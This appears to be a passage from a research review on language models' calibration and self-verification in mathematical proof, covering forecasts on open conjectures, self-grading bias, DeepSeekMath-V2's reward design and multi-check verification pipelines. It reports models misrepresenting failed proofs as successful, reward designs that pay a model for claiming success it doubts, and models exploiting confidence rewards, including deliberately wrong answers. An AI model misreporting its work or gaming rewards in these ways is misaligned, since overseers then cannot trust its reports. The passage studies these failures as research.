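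It is also unclear how much working time the model's forecasts assumed. The chance of solving a conjecture depends on how long one works on it. The original catalogue assumed an investigator with several weeks, but the study mentions one or two sessions, and Khaitan and colleagues give no figures for the effort spent on each conjecture. If the model was forecasting for weeks of work per problem and got much less, some of its overconfidence came from misunderstanding how much time it would have.

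### Whether the ranking is useful

The conjectures the model solved still tended to have higher forecasts than those it didn't (AUROC 0.714). The model solved four of the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with a limited computing budget would therefore have done better to start with the highest-rated conjectures.

This result is much less certain than the overconfidence, because it rests on nine successes that were not independent. One compactness argument settled two linked conjectures about magnetic fields, and one analysis of normal forms settled three more about a related family of singularities. Khaitan and colleagues grouped related conjectures and resampled the groups, which gave a 95% interval for AUROC from 0.41 to 0.91. Chance level, 0.5, is well inside that interval. The high bands in the table also contain few cases. Three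 successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate from about 14% to 69%.

The model solved problems with higher forecasts more often only among the lesser-known conjectures, which produced eight of its nine successes. It solved only one of the better-known conjectures, to which it had assigned 50%, the lowest forecast allowed. It didn't settle the pentagonal Faber–Krahn problem, to which it had assigned 85%. This is the conjecture that, among five-sided drums of equal area, the regular pentagon has the lowest fundamental tone.

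The instances may also have worked longer on the conjectures with high forecasts. If so, they would have solved more of those even if the forecasts initially had no predictive value. This possibility cannot be ruled out without records of effort per problem, and Khaitan and colleagues accept that their comparison does not establish a saving in computing power.

### What the model reported after trying

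The same study also has a more encouraging result. The model had predicted it would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it did not claim to have solved any of the 75 that stayed open. For those, it reported partial progress and named what was missing.

Among the 92 conjectures that were open at the time of the forecasts, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra claimed to have answered 11. All 11 answers were correct for the questions as written, and nine settled the questions that mathematicians had meant to ask. A reader who relied on the model's final reports instead of the forecasts would have been misled at most twice, both times because the question was badly worded. In the USAMO proofs of early 2025, by contrast, models presented nearly every failed attempt as a success.

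It is harder to judge how much credit the model deserves for this. A separate instance reviewed every claimed solution, and the published record gives only the final status, so the reviewer may have caught failures that the instance writing the proof missed. Under the working procedure, instances were also told to state the smallest remaining obstacle, which gave them a clear way to report an incomplete result. The USAMO prompt had no such provision. "No solution" is also a safe report, because it is wrong only if the model has a proof and fails to notice. Khaitan and colleagues did not ask for a probability that a finished proof was correct, so their numbers measure calibration only for the forecasts.

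### Confidence stated while writing a proof

Yang and colleagues collected models' confidence in particular proofs. Their benchmark, TCSAlgBench, contains 398 theorems from 138 papers accepted at STOC 2026 and COLT 2026. A model receives the theorem, the necessary definitions and an offline library of the earlier work that the paper cites, but not the paper itself. Because the accepted papers include proofs of these theorems, the uncertainty is mainly about whether the model's own proof is correct, not whether the theorem is true.

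Yang and colleagues tested confidence in a separate run through all 398 theorems for each of eight combinations of model and effort setting. While generating each proof, the model stated its confidence that the proof was correct as a number between 0 and 1, before any outside judgement. They compared these numbers with the verdicts of a panel of model verifiers and calculated the RMS calibration error.

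| Model | Effort setting | Proofs accepted | RMS calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 12.1% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | xhigh | 15.6% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 18.1% | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 10.1% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 10.8% | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | high | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | xhigh | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | max | 1.8% | 2.5 |

The same measure, calculated from the bands for the 87 conjectures, is about 52 points for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts. Even GPT-5.5, the worst of the other models, was far closer to its actual success rate.

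An RMS error has no sign, so it does not show directly whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. It does limit the model's average confidence, because the average gap between confidence and acceptance cannot exceed the RMS gap. GPT-5.5 at xhigh therefore had an average confidence of at most about 30%, and Opus 4.8's average was below 5% at every setting. GPT-5.5 was most likely overconfident. With 10.8% of its proofs passing, it would have had an error of only about 12 points if it had given every proof 0%, but its error was 19.1 points.

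Opus 4.8 has the lowest errors and the weakest results, with between seven and nine of its 398 proofs accepted at each setting. Uniformly low confidence would be enough to produce errors this low, even if the model was no more confident in its few good proofs than in the rest. The prompt also told models to say when they could not complete an argument. If Opus said this for most of the theorems, low confidence in those attempts was the only sensible answer. Even if the individual confidences were available, so few good proofs would allow only a rough estimate of how well the model distinguishes good proofs from bad ones.

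The same doubt applies to the 4.3-point error for GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh. Yang and colleagues used bins of about 40 proofs, which are small enough for chance alone to produce a noticeable error. If a model gave every proof 16% and 16% of them passed, random variation between the bins would still produce an error of about 5 points. Sol's error at xhigh is therefore about as low as this measure can detect, and it could reflect either useful confidence in individual proofs or a single well-chosen probability given to every proof. Yang and colleagues report no AUROC or Brier score for any model, and they say that saying more about single proofs would require Brier scores, reliability diagrams and expert labels.

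### Labels from model verifiers

All of these errors are measured against the judgments of language models. A preparatory step checked each proof's citations and rewrote the proof, and then three separate runs of GPT-5.5 read it. The proof counted as correct only if at least two runs passed it. The runs were told to treat any uncertain step as unproved.

One of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs from another part of the study, all written by GPT-5.5, and found every one correct. This suggests that the panel accepts few incorrect proofs, though ten is a small sample. The review covered no rejected proofs, so we don't know how often the panel rejects correct ones. If the panel rejects many correct proofs, for example over terse steps, the table makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

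Replacing the GPT-5.5 panel with Opus 4.8 gives some idea of how much the verdicts depend on the judge. For eight model settings, the number of theorems with an accepted proof in at least one of five runs changed by between −6 and +2, and the order of the models stayed the same. In another of the study's tests, the count fell from 84 to 72. GPT-5.5 had the largest errors even though the GPT-5.5 panel may have favored it, since a writer and a judge that miss the same mistakes would tend to agree.

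### Why the two gaps differ

The most obvious reason for the difference between 52 points and 19 or less is how the problems were selected. Yang and colleagues asked about every theorem in their set, so a model could give a low probability such as 2%. Khaitan and colleagues collected only forecasts of 50% or more. With a success rate of 10.3%, those forecasts had to be at least 39.7 points too high on average, so most of the 52-point gap follows from the model choosing problems it usually failed to solve.

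Seeing a finished proof may not make a model's confidence more accurate, judging by tests on programming tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the chance of success on 100 software problems, either before an attempt or after seeing the finished code. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the problems but gave an average probability of 73% when reviewing finished code. For all three models, estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, with AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, although the differences were not statistically significant. On one problem, a model gave 45% beforehand and named the detail most likely to go wrong. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible piece of code, but the code failed. Barkan and colleagues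 found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step programming tasks.

Criticism of the work may improve a model's confidence estimates more than the finished work itself does. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving a probability, the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 0.42 to 0.30. Models on TCSAlgBench probably had similar help. GPT-5.6 Sol at its max setting got 18.1% of its proofs accepted in the confidence runs, close to the 18.8% it reached elsewhere in the study after ten rounds of discussion with a critical verifier and far above its 5.8% in a single pass. If the confidence runs used the same discussion, the models had usually received objections to their proofs before they gave a probability. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the search for bugs lowered confidence in good and bad code by almost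 the same amount, so it improved calibration but did not help the model rank good code above bad.

### The effect of difficulty

Another possible explanation for the high forecasts is that the problems are hard. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found the "hard-easy effect" that psychologists have observed in people. As questions get harder, the models' confidence falls less than their accuracy, so they become more overconfident. This weak response to difficulty also makes them underconfident on easy questions.

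In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and stated the probability that the guess would be within a set number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models gave an average of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%.

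Difficulty by itself probably explains less than half of the 51-point gap between stated confidence and success rate on the conjectures in geometric analysis. The one-year questions had almost the same success rate, but confidence exceeded it by 25 points. This comparison is loose because the tasks have little else in common. But the effect of difficulty was also much weaker in the reasoning models than in the others, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra is a later and stronger reasoning model than any of them.

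Work on more recent models also suggests a small effect. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models forecast their success on command-line computer tasks before taking any action. Every model lowered its forecasts on the harder of two benchmarks, but success rates fell further, so overconfidence rose by 2 to 3 points. It went from 13 points to 15 for GLM-5.2, and from 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Overconfidence varied far more between models than between benchmarks.

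TCSAlgBench shows that a model can avoid overconfidence on hard problems. Opus 4.8 failed to prove the benchmark's theorems about 98% of the time and, whatever the reason, its average confidence was suitably low, at under 5%.

### The effect of longer reasoning

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared older open models before and after training on long reasoning. On AIME problems, which have only a final answer to check, Qwen2.5-32B got 9.7% right with a calibration error of 0.752. A version trained on long worked solutions got 65.7% right with a calibration error of 0.240.

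Most of that improvement came from better answers rather than better self-knowledge. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 85% before the training and 90% after it, so confidence was high all along and accuracy caught up with it. A further round of reinforcement learning, in a related model called Skywork, seems to have changed the confidence itself. Although accuracy dropped to 51.3%, calibration error fell to 0.183 and AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. None of these results are about proofs, and on research problems accuracy has not caught up with confidence.

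Within a single model, the length of the reasoning mostly reflects the difficulty of the question. Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning on science questions had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, as expected if hard questions lower both. Calibration error stayed roughly constant up to about 10,000 tokens. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments that changed the length directly by suppressing or inserting certain phrases in the reasoning. In one condition, the reasoning became much shorter but average confidence hardly changed.

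On TCSAlgBench, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort setting from high to max increased the share of accepted proofs from 12.1% to 18.1%, but its calibration error fell from 11.7 points to 4.3 at an intermediate setting, then rose to 10.8 at max. The calibration errors of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rose slightly with effort.

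## How a model grades its own proof

While developing DeepSeekMath-V2 in 2025, Shao and colleagues prompted their proof generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The generator tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out a problem, but it did not assess its own work as rigorously as the verifier did.

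Shao and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the comparison favors the verifier, which was trained specifically on grading. But the result may not be explained by a simple lack of grading skill, because in their training schedule each generator starts as a copy of the verifier and is then trained to write proofs. If the generator they observed started this way, it had either lost some of its grading skill or failed to use it on its own proofs.

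### Mistakes that affect both the proof and the check

A model that believes a false lemma may use it in a proof and then accept it when checking. Checking in a fresh conversation would not help, because the model would still believe the lemma. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an early version of its system for proving research-level results. One model wrote the proofs and checked them in separate calls, so the checker never saw the writer's working, but it still often missed subtle flaws, though the paper doesn't report how often.

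Self-checking catches some types of mistake better than others. *Discover and Prove* (2026) counts the errors of a system that must find an answer before proving it in Lean. On number theory and algebra problems, self-checking cut minor computational errors from nine to four. On combinatorics problems, the model often misread the question or imagined extra conditions, and self-checking did little to reduce those failures. A model that misreads a problem while solving it may well misread it again while checking.

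The clearest measurement comes from outside mathematics. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how easily each model's errors passed. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a checker that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

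The results for proofs are less uniform. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labeled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to competition problems. The three models then checked their own solutions and each other's. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in either other model's. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 was lenient with all three models' solutions. Its overall scores imply that it accepted about 97% of the correct steps and 56% of the incorrect ones.

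*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports no evidence of bias when models check their own proofs, but its figures for o3 make that conclusion less certain.

| Accuracy of the checker | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.91 |

o3 was a good judge of Gemini's proofs, and Gemini was a good judge of o3's. The only low score is for o3 judging itself, which is what shared mistakes would produce. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether o3 was too lenient or too strict, however, and Gemini shows no such drop.

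### The influence of earlier text

When a model grades a proof in the same response it wrote it in, all its earlier working is still in its context. An and colleagues call the resulting problem context contamination, meaning that the model tends to accept the arguments it has just given for each step.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answers. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five sets of problems with final answers. Another model marked each place where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and everything after the first such place counted as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and those that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%.

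A high rate of confirmation is not a fault in itself, since many of the confirmed answers were correct. But the reflections took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected less on harder problems, where they had more errors to find.

Kang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on examples containing different amounts of reflection. Training on examples with six candidate answers led to an average accuracy about 4 points higher than training on examples with one. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and later corrections contributed only 0.3 points. Models can therefore write long passages that look like checking, and get better at mathematics, without checking much. The study didn't include proofs, where a model could repair a step without changing its conclusion.

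How a model rereads its work also affects its verdict. In *SVSR* (2026), a study of problems that combine text and images, models that checked an answer by solving the problem again were strongly biased towards calling it correct. Looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts but was less accurate overall. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2026), Mei, Zhang and colleagues had models look for flaws in earlier reasoning and then give a new confidence in the answer. In one example, a model gave a wrong date for an artwork with 75% confidence. On the second reading, the model noted that the date rested on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered its confidence to 20%. The procedure improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on knowledge questions but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

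A model can sometimes check its own proofs strictly. In the later version of QED, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked proofs, but the checker saw only the problem and the finished proof. It examined the proof's structure and citations before going through the steps. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 decisions. With so few cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as about 16%. An and colleagues changed several things between versions, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

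### Training that ignores bad arguments

Reinforcement learning on final answers does not reward a model for finding a flaw in an argument that reaches the correct answer. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of responses with correct answers. During training on final answers alone, accuracy rose but this share stayed at around 30%.

Other estimates are lower. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for flaws in correct responses, and found them in 8% after training on answers alone and 6% after training that also took account of the steps. In a synthetic logic task, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that 94.6% of the steps asserted by a model trained only on answers were valid. But those responses averaged about 50 steps, including nearly three invalid ones. These errors may be harmless when only the answer counts, but even one can make a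 proof invalid.

Training on answers can also directly worsen a model's confidence estimates. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models on mathematics problems with numerical answers and asked for a confidence after each answer. With training, the AUROC of these confidences fell from 0.644 to 0.502 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 0.609 to 0.528 for one with 30 billion, leaving both close to chance. After training, the smaller model got 78.9% of its answers right and had an expected calibration error of 21.1 points, the same error it would have had if it had stated complete certainty every time.

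These results fit Shao and colleagues' claim that models trained on final answers often accept incorrect proofs, even when the flaws are obvious. This leniency applies no matter who wrote the proof. For example, when o3-mini graded models' solutions to the 2025 USAMO, it gave far too many points to nearly every model, including itself.

### Preference for a model's own output

Models might also favor their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and describes the effect as real but small, varied and mostly due to style. Among 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favored their own output, nine disfavored it and three did neither. DeepSeek-V3.2, a close relative of the model behind DeepSeekMath-V2, had the second-strongest preference for its own output.

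Some of a model's apparent preference for its own answers comes from difficulty in judging. A model that can't solve a problem may wrongly prefer its own bad answer, but it may make the same mistake with a bad answer from an equally capable model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusted for this on a set of mathematics problems, and the measured self-preference fell by an average of 99%.

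Self-preference also seems to matter little for proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared models' grades for university-level proofs with experts' grades. After adjusting for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the judge, it found that judges gave their own model family a bonus of at most 0.03, far too small to explain how much they inflated grades overall. Individual models can still favor themselves more strongly. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific tasks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of its three judges but gave itself a bonus of 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models. Grok 4.5's bonus was only 0.11.

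No experiment on proofs has yet separated all these causes. A model's preference for its own output looks like the weakest general explanation. Shared mistakes and the influence of earlier text have better support. Training on final answers alone would make both harder to overcome, because it gives a model little practice in criticizing arguments.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade itself

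Shao and colleagues tried to remove the leniency by training the model to assess itself. They had a model write and repeatedly revise proofs for 17,503 problems from the contest website Art of Problem Solving, and mathematical experts graded a sample of the proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. They used these grades to train the verifier first, through reinforcement learning, to write an analysis of each proof and predict the expert's grade. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* was the expert's grade and *s′* was the verifier's prediction.

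The verifier could still earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof a low grade while citing flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws named in an analysis exist and whether they justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the predicted grades less accurate. These quality scores also came from the meta-verifier, so they are not an independent test.

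Next came the generator, which had to write a proof, an analysis of that proof and a grade for it. Its prompt described a wrong solution passed off as correct as the worst possible response, and warned: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The verifier graded the proof, and the meta-verifier scored the analysis. For a correctly formatted response, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m$$

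where *s* is now the verifier's grade for the proof, *s′* is the generator's own grade and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the self-analysis. The table shows the reward when the self-analysis is fully valid (*m* = 1).

| Verifier's grade | Generator gives itself 1 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
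| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

For any given proof, the generator gets the highest reward when its grade agrees with the verifier's. It gets 0 for grading a wrong proof as perfect, 0.24 for grading it as wrong, and 1 for grading a correct proof as correct. Improving the proof raises the reward more than acknowledging its flaws does, so the best strategy is to find and fix as many flaws as possible before answering.

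As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the verifier read each new proof several times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures.

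### Whether the training worked

The generator's grades for its own proofs helped identify the better ones. Shao and colleagues tested it on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the candidate problems for that year's exam. The generator made 32 attempts at each problem, each time writing, grading and revising a proof until it gave itself a perfect grade or reached a limit of up to eight rounds. The proof with the best self-assigned grade scored significantly higher than the average of the 32 final proofs. More rounds of revision also raised the average, so the self-assessments seem to have guided useful changes.

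DeepSeek's own verifier decided which proofs were good, by majority vote over 32 readings, and DeepSeek had trained the generator to predict this verifier's grades. If both missed the same flaw, the generator's grade for its own proof and the test score would both be too high, making the method look better than it was. The same verifier also scored the comparison in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems.

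The contest results came from a much larger search that could stop once a proof had passed 64 checks, and human experts graded them. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. DeepSeek's experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model beat a version of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

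These results show that the model can write good proofs, but they provide less evidence about how accurately it grades them. The most relevant finding is that, on problems it didn't fully solve, the generator "typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs". This is a clear change from the generator that claimed correctness despite obvious flaws. But the three contests contain only four problems that the model didn't fully solve, including IMO Problem 6, for which OpenAI's experimental model also returned no answer. Shao and colleagues don't report how often experts rejected a proof to which the generator had given full marks, so a reader can't tell how far to trust a perfect self-assigned grade.

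Some evidence suggests that self-checking is a general skill that training can improve. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to check their own solutions and found that they also got better at checking other models' solutions. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2's pass-or-fail verdicts to train another model on proofs, but warns that such rewards are more vulnerable to the judge's quirks than checks of final answers are. A flaw that DeepSeekMath-V2 tends to miss could therefore become common in the other model's proofs.

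### Why the reward teaches verdicts rather than probabilities

Even a generator that responded perfectly to DeepSeek's reward would not learn to state how sure it was. Suppose that a proof has probability *q* of getting a 1 from the verifier and otherwise gets a 0. Leaving aside the meta-verifier, and allowing the generator to reply with any number *p* from 0 to 1, the expected reward for self-grading is proportional to

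$$q\,p + (1-q)(1-p) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,p$$

This is a straight line in *p*, so the best reply is always at one end. It is 1 if *q* is above one half and 0 if *q* is below it. A reward based on squared error has a different optimum:

$$1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 = 1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the generator does best by stating its actual probability. The table compares the two rewards for a generator that is 60% sure of its proof.

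| Reply | Expected reward with absolute error | Expected reward with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When self-grades are scored by absolute error, a generator that gives its proof a 60% chance of being correct and one that gives it a 99% chance should both report a grade of 1, so the grade doesn't show the difference in confidence. DeepSeek's middle grade of 0.5 doesn't show it either, because it means that a proof has minor errors, not that it has a 50% chance of being correct.

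The meta-verifier strengthens the incentive to claim success, because the generator is rewarded for admitting failure only if it identifies a real flaw. Suppose the generator estimates that its proof has a 40% chance of being correct and that, if the proof is wrong, it has a 50% chance of finding the error. It earns the self-grading reward 40% of the time if it calls the proof correct, but only 30% of the time (60% × 50%) if it calls the proof wrong, because it must also identify the error. It therefore earns more by claiming success, even though it rates the proof as probably wrong. Shao and colleagues don't report whether their generator learned to claim success in such cases.

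### Training with scoring rules

A reward that is highest on average when a model states its true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Squared error is the standard example. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues combined it with a reward for correct answers. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* as the stated confidence, their reward is

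$$R = y - (p-y)^2$$

A confident correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and a confident wrong answer earns −1. If a model has probability *q* of being right and reports *q* as its confidence, its expected reward is *q*², so it still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be correct.

Some other proper scoring rules lack this advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points on average but loses 0.69 to the logarithmic penalty. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, incurs no penalty, so the model scores higher by deliberately answering wrongly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions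 in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets when the reward scheme allows it.

Finlay and colleagues compared several such schemes on mathematics. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. It trains the first confidence to match the model's success rate on the problem, and the second to match whether the particular answer is right. The table shows results for the second confidence on 1,000 problems not used in training.

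| Training reward | ECE, 7B model | AUROC, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | AUROC, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Correct answers and squared error | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Both scoring-rule methods made confidence much more useful and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. These results are probably somewhat too favorable, since Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which version of each model to report. Calibration was also much worse on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The models answered only about 5% of them correctly, and CALIBER's calibration error was 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one. Training on problems that a model usually solves may therefore leave it badly overconfident on problems it nearly always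 gets wrong, which still include many research-level theorems.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train abstention directly. They told a model the confidence threshold for answering, penalized wrong answers more heavily when the threshold was higher, and gave no points for "I don't know". The model should have answered only when its chance of being right exceeded the threshold, but it abstained about equally often at every threshold and refused too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

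Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated a confidence and a separate rule decided whether to keep the answer. Averaging the original reward over all thresholds produced the same combination of correctness and squared error that Damani and colleagues had used. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on BeyondAIME, a hard set of mathematics problems. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could abstain, averaged over the thresholds. The gain was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with its own starting point, so GPT-5 may still answer more questions correctly.

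None of these experiments with scoring rules tested proofs. Finlay and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained on problems whose final answers a program could check, which gave them a reliable value of *y* for every attempt. To train on proofs, developers would need either a verifier or experts to grade a very large number of proofs. With a verifier, they could replace the absolute error in DeepSeek's reward with squared error and let the generator state any probability. But the generator would then learn to predict whether the verifier will accept a proof. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of flaw, the generator would earn the highest reward by stating 100% confidence in proofs that contain it.

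## Repeated checks and panels of verifiers

In 2025, a model's claim to have proved something was very weak evidence that it had. *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of human-graded contest proofs, contains more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and only 114 of them include an admission of failure. OpenAI's o3 produced 109 of those. Developers therefore looked for a better signal, and the most common approach is to check a proof repeatedly and accept it only if it keeps passing.

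### The generate, verify and refine loop

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a simple form of repeated checking. A model drafts a solution and tries to improve it. In a separate call, the same model checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report that separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification. The model can delete items it finds mistaken from the report, then revises the solution and submits it for another check. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five out of five checks, and gives up if serious problems persist.

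With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5 in every role, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. The same models had scored at most 38% when they picked the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang give no error rates for the verifier. In their experience it seldom misses a critical error, and if it does, running it a few more times "would very likely catch it". The last claim holds only if each run has a fresh chance of noticing the error.

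Shao and colleagues use the same loop on a larger scale for DeepSeekMath-V2. Their search starts with 64 proofs and revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 of its checks. Every contest problem that their experts judged fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

### Wrong proofs that pass five checks

Huang and Yang's pipeline did much worse on the 30 harder problems of IMO-ProofBench. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, gave the pipeline up to 100 runs per problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it earned 24.8% of the points. Yet the pipeline's own verifier had given five perfect grades to a solution on 28 of the 30 problems, according to Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, and most of these solutions were completely wrong.

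Dang and colleagues examined one such failure from their own run of the pipeline. The solution to a problem about functions included a statement that it was incomplete, because it had not ruled out one class of functions. It still passed five checks in a row. When they checked it another 20 times, it passed only six. At that rate, a solution passes five checks in a row about once in 400 tries. This is unlikely for any one solution, but a search with 100 runs and up to 30 rounds of checking in each gives many chances for it to happen.

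The solution's admission that it was partial seems to have helped it pass. After Dang and colleagues deleted the admission, the solution failed all 20 checks. They conclude that the verifier, once told that the solution was partial, checked only whether the partial results were true. The model had abstained, as instructed, but the pipeline recorded the abstention as a success.

Revision can also make wrong proofs harder to detect, because the model fixes the flaws listed in each bug report and leaves the ones the verifier misses. Dang and colleagues call the result a "cognitive well", a wrong solution that both the writer and the verifier judge basically correct. To counter this, their system extracts the claims a proof depends on and tries to prove each claim, and its negation, in a fresh conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55% on the 30 problems. Without this step, it scored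 34.3%, even with ample compute.

### Nemotron at the 2026 IMO

Nvidia's Nemotron system, which scored one point above the gold-medal cutoff at the 2026 IMO, applies a stricter test. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes three checkpoints, versions of one model saved after different training. GA is the general release. SFT had extra training on examples of proofs, revisions and checks. RL was trained to write proofs by reinforcement learning, with a reward like DeepSeek's but without the part for accurate self-assessment.

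For each problem, the three checkpoints wrote 384 proofs in the first round, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies. The RL and SFT checkpoints then each read every proof eight times, without a reference solution, and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0 each time. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 scores were 1. If no proof passed, it sent up to 16 of the best ones back with criticisms and generated 192 revisions, for a maximum of eight rounds. Finally, all three checkpoints gave each remaining candidate a grade out of seven to choose which proof to submit.

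The system also kept a running estimate of its total score by adding up the best average verifier score for each problem and scaling the sum to 42 points. At the deadline the estimate was about 32, while the official graders awarded 30. After the contest, Nvidia's team had Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 grade the leading proofs as an outside jury, which also gave a total of about 32.

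All of the excess came from Problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave those proofs one point each, while the internal verifier and the jury each gave them about four points in total. The team attributes this to a blind spot that the models share. That is plausible, since the jury's members came from three other companies and still overscored the proofs by the same amount. But neither the verifier nor the jury had the official marking schemes, so they may have noticed the errors in the proofs and given too much partial credit.

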